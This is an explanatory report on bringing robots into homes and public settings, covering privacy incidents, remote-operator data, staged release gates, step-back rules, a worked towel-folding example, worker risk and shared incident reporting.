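A home robot might also prevent injuries by taking over a dangerous chore, such as mowing. Researchers at Nationwide Children's Hospital estimated that American emergency departments treated about 8,500 children a year for lawnmower injuries between 1990 and 2014. Even a merely decent robot mower could be safer than a parent on a ride-on mower with a child nearby. Few indoor chores are dangerous enough for the same argument to apply.

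### Who gets to see inside the home

Robot vacuums have a worse record on privacy than on injuries. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba took pictures inside people's homes. iRobot sent them to the data company Scale AI, whose workers labelled the objects in them so that the vacuum could learn to avoid things such as cables and pet waste. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had posted some of the pictures, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet, in private online groups.

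iRobot said that these were special development models, and that the people who had them were employees or paid testers who had signed agreements. It had even put a green sticker on the robots to say that they were recording. Several testers later told the magazine that they hadn't understood that people would look at the images. This was careful data collection by the standards of the industry, away from ordinary customers, and it still went wrong at a stage that the testers never saw.

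Strangers have also gained remote access to home robots. In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities. They used one to shout racist abuse at a family in Minnesota and another to chase a dog around a house in Los Angeles. Owners had to enter a PIN in the phone app to see the camera's view, but neither the robot nor the company's servers checked it, so an intruder could skip that step. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to drive his DJI vacuum with a game controller had accidentally gained access to about 7,000 others, including their cameras and floor plans.

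Hacking a humanoid could also create a physical danger. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots, including a humanoid, that could allow one infected robot to take over others nearby. Someone who hijacks a vacuum can spy on people and shout at them, but someone who hijacks a robot with hands might unlock the front door or turn on the stove. Børnich has acknowledged that a breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post. A home robot therefore needs limits on speed and force that no remote command can override.

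### Data, operators and visitors

Privacy conflicts with learning from deployment. Ynetnews' *NEO* quotes Børnich as saying, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product." 1X tells customers that it uses data from real tasks to train NEO, doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and lets owners opt out, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But an owner who opts out of training may still need an operator, who sees and hears through the robot during a session, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains.

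Suppose an owner books a remote operator to clear the table using the robot. During the session, a neighbour drops in with her son and starts to talk about her divorce, and the operator hears it live. If the robot drops a cup, the company may save the clip as a useful failure, have a worker elsewhere watch it to label the mistake, and train the next version of the robot's policy on it. Only the owner agreed to this. If the neighbour objects a month later, the company can delete the clip, but the version trained on it is already in other people's homes.

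1X offers several protections, and other companies describe similar ones. How well each one works depends on technical details, which Red Hot Cyber complains that manufacturers often leave unclear.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring people | An operator or labeller can't easily recognise a face or see a body | Voices, letters and family photographs can still identify someone |
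| No-go areas | The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms | It may still see or hear through an open door |
| Approval and time windows | No operator connects without the owner's agreement | Visitors may arrive during the session |
| Opting out of training | Recordings don't feed later versions | The operator still sees the room live |
| Processing on the robot | Video need not leave the home | The robot can't get remote help, and the fleet learns less |

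Blurring can also make the robot less safe. An operator needs to see a child's hand beside the plate, even if the child's face is hidden. A better filter would replace each person with a plain outline that shows where their hands and feet are. It should run on the robot, before the video leaves the house, because a filter on the company's servers leaves the original video exposed to anyone who breaks into them.

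Ynetnews describes NEO's no-go areas as rooms the robot is not allowed to enter under remote control. Buyers could easily miss the remote-control condition. Unless the same rule applies when the robot acts by itself, it could still go into the bathroom and record there.

Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies* reports that NEO runs basic behaviours on its own computer but has no fully offline mode. A developer could reduce the amount of video leaving the home by uploading only short clips of failures. If a robot works for three hours a day, fails at four small tasks and uploads 30 seconds of each, the company receives two minutes of video, or about 1% of what the robot saw. The company would lose most of the recordings of successes, which methods such as RECAP also learn from. The clips may also show people more often than a random sample would, since robots tend to fail when somebody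 gets in the way.

None of these measures amounts to a visitor's consent. A light that shows when someone is watching or recording would at least let visitors know before they start to talk, and a spoken "stop recording" command that works for anyone in the room would let them end the recording. The fairest default for children, cleaners and carers who are there every week is to keep no recordings of them.

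### Starting early or waiting

The case for letting robots learn in homes soon is that homes contain situations no developer would think to stage. A robot that will live with a dog also has to encounter one eventually. Levine's argument about correctable mistakes applies to much of the work, since most household failures leave only a mess, such as a pile of laundry. And an adult who wants a clumsy, expensive robot should generally be free to have one.

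People who favour waiting can reply that robots still fail in nearly half of their attempts at three gentle chores. Figure's own results weaken the argument for hurrying, because most of its improvement came from recordings of people. Developers can keep collecting such recordings, and have robots practise in rented homes, while the robots get better, and a family loses very little by waiting another year.

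Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different chores and households. The case for starting early is convincing where a mistake does little harm, is easy to see and affects only people who agreed to the risk. Wherever the robot works near heat, stairs or medicines, or near someone who can't get out of its way, the case for waiting is stronger. The table applies these criteria to robots with the abilities reported in late 2026.

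| Chore | Home with only consenting adults | Home with young children or frail people |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry at a fixed station | Start now | Start now, in a room they can't enter while it runs |
| Picking up clothes and toys | Start now, with a slow robot on one floor | Only while they are out |
| Loading the dishwasher | Start with plastic and sturdy plates; a person loads knives and glasses | Wait |
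| Carrying things on stairs | Wait | Wait |
| Cooking and serving hot drinks | Wait | Wait |
| Sorting medicines, or lifting and washing someone | Wait | Wait |

A disabled adult may reasonably want a robot sooner than the right-hand column allows. If they understand the risk and can stop the robot themselves, by voice or with a switch they can reach, it could start by fetching light objects, but it should not start by feeding them, because a person who is choking may be unable to tell it to stop.

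The same household can also move from one column to another. A retired couple may have the house to themselves all week but have three grandchildren visiting on Saturday. They can't rely on the robot to detect that different rules now apply, and its cameras may miss a child behind the sofa, so the couple should switch it off before the children arrive.

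## In what order should robots enter new settings, and what should each step require?

Developers decide which settings whole fleets of robots are ready for, just as a couple decides for one robot when they switch it off before their grandchildren arrive. Developers disagree about where a robot should start, but wherever it starts, there is a good case for changing only one thing about its work at a time.

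### Three places to start

Goldberg would start with robots that engineers have already made useful, at commercial sites where customers pay for the work. Each robot would then move on to what Goldberg calls adjacent skills, such as stacking for Ambi's parcel sorters or merging onto highways for Waymo's cars. An adjacent skill can bring unfamiliar dangers, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows.

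Commercial work doesn't guarantee much data, either. Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record of any humanoid maker, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility earned only $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026. Nine facilities had committed to using its robots, but only one customer had confirmed a deployment. This is a stronger argument against sending humanoids to warehouses than against Goldberg's position, because Goldberg's examples are machines built for one kind of job.

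Levine focuses more on the size of the job than on the type of site. He told Patel that robots would follow the path of coding assistants, which began by completing single functions and took on larger pieces of work as they improved. He told Heater that some uses require speed and robustness and others common sense, so robots will be ready for them at different times. A developer could therefore start wherever someone wants a narrow task done, including in a home.

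But even a narrow task can require judgement. In a kitchen-cleaning test by Physical Intelligence, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, then picked it up and put it away without washing it again, even though it had the motor skills for the job.

1X turned to homes after trying commercial work. Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes* reports that 1X's wheeled robot Eve was ready for logistics and security jobs by 2022. According to TBPN Digest's *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), the company now argues that a factory yields only about 20 to 30 hours of useful training data, while homes keep producing new layouts and social situations. Børnich, 1X's CEO, also thinks robots can learn some behaviour only from people. He told NVIDIA's AI Podcast that robots "have to live and learn among us" to be careful around a pet or hold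 a door for an older person.

*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* describes NEO as a bet that many homes will supply varied data and skilled remote operators will supply good data. It also warns that the robot will be slow and will probably break some of its owner's things.

The 20-to-30-hour figure comes from a company that benefits if people believe it, and it fits repetitive work better than varied work. Ambi's models were still improving after training on 20 million images from its parcel machines. Even 1X starts in a studio rather than with customers. According to a 2024 version of its website, expert operators demonstrate tasks there before any robot enters the real world, and in June 2025 the company was testing NEO in employees' homes.

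| Strategy | What would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial sites first | Data from paid work reduces the new data a robot needs for unrelated jobs | Ambi's sorting data helped with stacking, which is a similar job |
| A narrow task in any setting | Each new task takes less time to learn, and harm stays low even among the public | A customer of Physical Intelligence reports steady gains, but the company's RECAP tests didn't count harmful failures |
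| Homes early | Data from customers' homes improves robots more than recordings of people and rented homes do, with few injuries | Figure got most of its improvement from recordings of people |

A direct test would train three copies of one policy, each on 1,000 hours of data from a different setting: a parcel depot, rented homes or customers' homes. Engineers would then count each copy's successes and harmful failures in the same unfamiliar homes.

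Until such results exist, developers can combine the strategies by starting a narrow task at a commercial site, where trained staff can step in, and moving it towards homes as the evidence accumulates. Most tasks would then reach homes late, but harmless ones would reach them fairly early.

### Loosening one limit at a time

Staged release means giving a robot more freedom in small steps, with a release gate before each one. A developer can separately loosen at least five operating limits: the place, the task, the speed, the people present and the level of supervision. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that no single level of autonomy can describe a physical system. For example, one laboratory machine may plan its own experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs day and night on a fixed procedure.

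Engineers can usually tell what caused a problem if only one thing about a robot's deployment changes at a time. If a hotel sends its robot to a new floor, doubles its speed and removes the attendant in the same week, and near misses then triple, engineers can't tell which change was responsible.

The method also keeps testing manageable. If each of the five limits has three levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A robot that starts with every limit at its tightest and loosens one limit by one level at each step reaches the loosest combination in ten steps, so the developer has to gather evidence on only 11 combinations, including the first. Approval should cover only those 11, because a robot that is safe working fast in an empty room and slowly near people may still be dangerous working fast near people.

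Some moves unavoidably change several things at once, as when a robot goes from a laundry to a guest room with different floors, lighting and objects. For these moves, the developer should tighten the other limits, for example by halving the robot's speed and putting an attendant beside it, much as Waymo has put specialists back behind the wheel on freeways. The developer should also keep the software the same during the move, or engineers won't know whether the new room or the update caused a failure.

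The October 2026 monograph *Physical AI*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a release process for new software that would also suit new settings. The developer fixes the acceptance criteria before the trial, starts with a few supervised robots and keeps others on the old version for comparison. More robots join only after the first few have operated in the full range of working conditions, including long shifts with warm motors. A short run of successes is not enough, since 20 in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of 14%. The developer also reports results separately for each hardware version, such as each type of gripper.

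The criteria should consider how the robot succeeded as well as how often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts into four outcomes. The table applies these to two invented robots.

| Result in 1,000 attempts | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success: does the task without breaking a safety rule | 940 | 900 |
| Unsafe success: does the task but breaks a rule | 28 | 1 |
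| Safe failure: doesn't do the task, but endangers nobody | 30 | 98 |
| Unsafe failure: doesn't do the task and creates a danger | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary success rate | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| Safe-success rate | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| Unsafe outcomes | 30 | 2 |

Robot B is the better candidate for a setting with more people because Robot A endangers people 15 times as often, despite its higher success and safe-success rates. Robot B's 98 safe failures would annoy its owner, but they are also good training data.

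### Six stages

Zhu and Cai propose a sequence for physical systems, mainly those in laboratories. Engineers first test the policy on recorded or simulated data, then on real hardware with harmless materials and conservative limits. Next, experts supervise a restricted set of procedures, with stop conditions they wrote in advance. Engineers then deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings. The system gets longer unattended periods or more freedom only after these steps.

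The table extends this approach to robots that will work among the public.

| Stage | Evidence required to enter | Data gained | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal away from people | The policy works in simulation, and the real robot's stop button and force limits work even when the policy gives bad commands | How real arms drop, jam and miss things | It exceeds a speed or force limit, and returns to simulation |
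| Test site with consenting adults | It meets criteria fixed beforehand and reaches its safe state after every deliberate fault | How people interrupt, correct and misunderstand it | It presses on someone harder than the contact limit allows, or a participant can't stop it |
| Closed work area | It has caused no harm in an agreed number of hours at the test site, and trained staff have time to deal with it | Real objects, long shifts and worn parts | Someone comes within reach and it doesn't slow down, or staff start to bypass a safeguard |
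| Public area with staff beside the robot | Near misses in the closed area are rare and not increasing, and it has passed tests with child-sized dummies | How guests, children and crowds behave | It fails to slow for a bystander, or the person beside it is often busy elsewhere |
| Remote supervision | Staff beside it have almost never had to act within seconds, and it reaches its safe state without a network | Unusual situations from many sites | Someone is hurt, or only a quick human reaction prevents it, or calls for help wait too long |
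| Unattended work | Remote staff have not had to prevent harm in enough hours to support the injury target, and the robot reliably reports its own failures | Rare events and slow wear | Someone finds damage that the robot did not report |

A stage applies to one task in one place, not to the robot as a whole. The same robot might fold towels unattended in a locked laundry but need an attendant beside it in the lobby. Some tasks should stay at an early stage permanently. For example, a robot that helps someone out of bed may always need a carer in the room.

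No list of tests covers everything a robot will encounter among the public. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) reports that panellists at this year's SAE World Congress, an engineering conference, recommended combining several kinds of evidence with clearly defined operating limits. Zhu and Cai add that the final evidence must come from the environment where the robot will work. A perfect record in a laundry is a reason to try the robot in a guest room, but only under close supervision.

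### When should a robot go back a stage?

The developer should write the step-back rules before each trial, when no angry customer or launch date can influence the decision. An injury should always trigger a step back, but many rules can take effect before anyone is hurt. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the hypothetical example of a camera update that leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but slows its control cycles. The delay that 99% of cycles stay under rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past a limit of 100. The paper recommends restricting the robot's movement, stopping the update from spreading and restoring the previous version without waiting for a collision.

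A rule based on near misses has to allow for chance. Suppose a robot had four near misses per 1,000 hours when it passed its last gate, and the rule sends it back after nine or more in the next 1,000 hours. If the true rate is still four, the robot will be sent back needlessly about 2% of the time. If the true rate has tripled, the rule will catch the change about 85% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. Accepting more false alarms may be worthwhile near children.

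Engineers then need to find the cause, because a robot that has had too few tests near people needs more tests, while one that has lost an old skill needs retraining or its previous software. *RoboLineage* (2026), a system for managing robot policies and their data, records every release decision as deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, along with the evidence for it.

Some failures come from the hardware rather than the policy. *Physical AI* points out that a loose camera mount needs repair, and that retraining on every failure could teach the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. If a part is worn, it may be enough to return that one robot to an earlier step, but if a shared policy is at fault, every robot doing that task should go back.

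### A towel-folding robot, from the laundry to a home

A hypothetical robot with two arms on a wheeled base has already passed rehearsal and a test site. It starts in a hotel laundry with its base locked beside a table, its arms limited to 0.5 metres per second and a trained worker nearby. Ten such robots work 16 hours a day for 60 days, a total of 9,600 hours. At 40 towels an hour each, they fold 384,000 towels and injure nobody.

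The hotel robot's record is excellent evidence that it can be trusted to fold, but weak evidence about injuries. By the 3/n rule, the record is still consistent with about 310 serious injuries per million hours, so the hotel has little reason to relax its safeguards against injury.

In vacant guest rooms, the developer halves the arm speed and has an attendant stay with the robot. For the first week, the robot only drives around the rooms with its arms folded. It then folds clean towels on the desk, and later hangs them in the bathroom. The attendant starts to work in the next room only after all this has gone well. The hotel's booking system keeps the robot out of any room that a guest has not left, and the robot stops if the door opens.

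In the third week, the robot drops a clean towel beside the toilet, picks it up, folds it perfectly and hangs it for the next guest. Its software records a success. The attendant reports the mistake, the same one Physical Intelligence's robot made with the plate. The laundry table had a raised edge, so towels almost never fell there and nobody had discovered the problem.

Under the developer's rules, this is an unsafe success, so the robot stops working in rooms the hotel is about to let and practises in unsold ones. Engineers train it to put any towel that touches the floor into the dirty bag, then test it with 60 deliberate drops. Even if it gets all 60 right, it could still make the mistake up to 5% of the time, so attendants keep checking the towels for a while. The laundry robots use the same policy, so they need the same test.

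Moving the robot into an occupied home changes the place, the people, the supervision and the towels it handles, so the developer puts tighter limits on everything else. The robot goes back to working at a fixed table with its base locked. The first households contain only adults who have agreed to take part, and a technician stays in the room. Later, a remote operator replaces the technician, but the base stays locked. The robot drives around the home only after it passes another set of checks.

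Moving from hotel towels to a family's laundry may be a bigger step than the shared word "towel" suggests. Another 2026 survey, *Physical AI*, warns that tasks with similar names can differ in physical difficulty and in how much human help they involve. A hotel's towels come in a few sizes and arrive clean, while a family's laundry basket may also contain a sleeping cat or a brooch with an open pin.

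| Evidence | After the move to vacant rooms | After the move to a home |
|---|---|---|
| Folding skill | Still counts for the hotel's towels, after a check under the new lighting | Counts for similar towels, but worn, large or hooded ones need new tests |
| Arm force and speed limits | Still count if the arm and gripper are the same | Count for healthy adults at the table, but not for children or frail people |
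| Stability and stopping | Engineers must test them again with the base unlocked | The fixed-table results from the laundry count, and driving needs new tests with rugs, stairs and pets |
| Noticing mistakes | Needs new tests, such as with towels on the bathroom floor | Needs new tests with objects and animals in the basket |
| Hours without an injury | Count for folding at a table, while driving starts from zero | Start again, because residents behave differently from trained staff |
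| People's ability to step in | The developer must test it with attendants | The developer must test it with residents, then with remote operators |
| Privacy | Needs checks for belongings that guests leave behind | Needs new checks for residents and visitors |

In homes, the number of households matters as well as the number of hours. If the robot works in 30 homes without encountering a hazard, such as a cat in the basket, that hazard could still exist in almost one home in ten. Another thousand hours in the same homes would barely change that figure, but another 30 homes would roughly halve it.

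### Is staging worth the delay?

Staging can be slow, and a start-up may run out of money before it passes the last gate. But different tasks can advance at the same time. While the robots' towel work moves to guest rooms, the developer can start them folding sheets in the laundry. Much of the earlier evidence also carries over, as the table shows, so each move requires repeating only part of the testing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends limited tests after minor changes and a fuller evaluation when a change affects the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards people face. Even a justified delay is hard on someone who can't dress or eat without help, which is a good reason to introduce useful, low-risk help for disabled adults early.

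A developer who says that competitors will skip the stages is harder to answer. Suppose a company that skips them wins three points' worth of business from its rival, and the resulting accidents cost each company two points because buyers lose trust in both.

| One company's result | Its rival stages | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It stages | 0 | −5 |
| It skips | +1 | −4 |

Each company does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, but if both skip, each ends up at −4 instead of 0. Goldberg warned Rodriguez of a similar shared loss, in which exaggerated expectations could collapse and leave the whole field short of funding. Good intentions may not prevent this. But if hotels, insurers or regulators demanded evidence at each gate, and a company lost more than one point for lacking it, staging would become the better choice whatever its rival did.

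*It Can Think* argues that narrow, reliable jobs teach a robot little. Early sites that offer only such jobs could also teach it bad habits, such as assuming that everything on the table is a towel or that nobody will reach across it. The developer can counter this by deliberately varying the work, and *It Can Think* suggests employing a team to keep inventing new tasks. Engineers can also test for bad habits before each move to a new setting, for instance by putting a hand-sized object under a towel.

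In a closed work area, developers can test a robot's motors, safe state and reporting system for thousands of hours where a mistake is unlikely to hurt a child. The results are useful even if the robot learns nothing new about folding.

The objection about workers is the most serious. People call a laundry low-risk partly because the public isn't there, but someone who works beside the robot for eight hours a day, 230 days a year, spends 1,840 hours a year near it. At an early rate of ten serious injuries per million hours, that worker would have about a one in 54 chance of a serious injury each year. A hotel guest who spent ten minutes near the same robot would have about a one in 600,000 chance.

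Developers should apply the same injury target to each worker as to each customer, and calculate each person's risk from the hours they spend near the robot. Workers should help write the conditions for stopping the robot, since they are often the first to notice when it has learned something unsafe. They should also be able to refuse to work near it without losing pay. If an employer can't meet the target with people working nearby, the robot should work behind a fence or at night, when the area is empty.

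### Sharing incidents and checking the evidence

A single company may not operate its robots for enough hours to notice a rare danger. Suppose a fault injures someone on average once in a million hours, and ten companies each operate their robots for 300,000 hours a year. Each company has about a 26% chance of seeing such an injury in a year. If they share their reports, each has a 95% chance of learning of at least one. A company could then fix the fault before it hurt any of its own customers.

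AI incident databases already collect reports of near-harms as well as harms, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026). For robots, a useful report would give the software and hardware versions, the task, the place, who was nearby, who was supervising and what happened. Companies would also have to report their robots' total hours on each task. The reports should include tasks that a robot completed unsafely, because otherwise they would miss cases like the towel from the bathroom floor.

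Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* proposes common incident categories and compatible records so that investigators can trace a fault across companies and countries. It would still restrict access to personal and security-sensitive information. For example, a household should be able to report that a robot dropped a cup without publishing a video of its kitchen.

Companies may hide incidents if honest reports make them look worse than their rivals. A partial solution comes from aviation, where American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. A pilot who does so within ten days usually avoids a penalty for an unintentional violation. Robot companies could get similar protection for near misses they report promptly, but not for injuries they conceal.

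Independent checks make it harder to present a weak record as a strong one. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, they matter most when developers choose the test scenarios themselves or have to interpret ambiguous results. An outside tester could choose which homes the towel robot visits, put unexpected objects in the basket and compare the reported hours with the robot's original logs.

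Such checks cost money, so more dangerous uses should require more of them. *Physical AI* sorts robots into five illustrative levels of risk. It places a fenced industrial robot in the second-lowest level, which mainly calls for a machinery assessment and tests of the fence and other protections. Hazardous household work and lifting elderly people are in the second-highest, which calls for independent evaluation and incident reporting. On that scale, the towel robot could enter the laundry with the developer's own tests and the hotel's risk assessment, but an outside body should review the evidence before the robot handles anything hot or sharp in a home.
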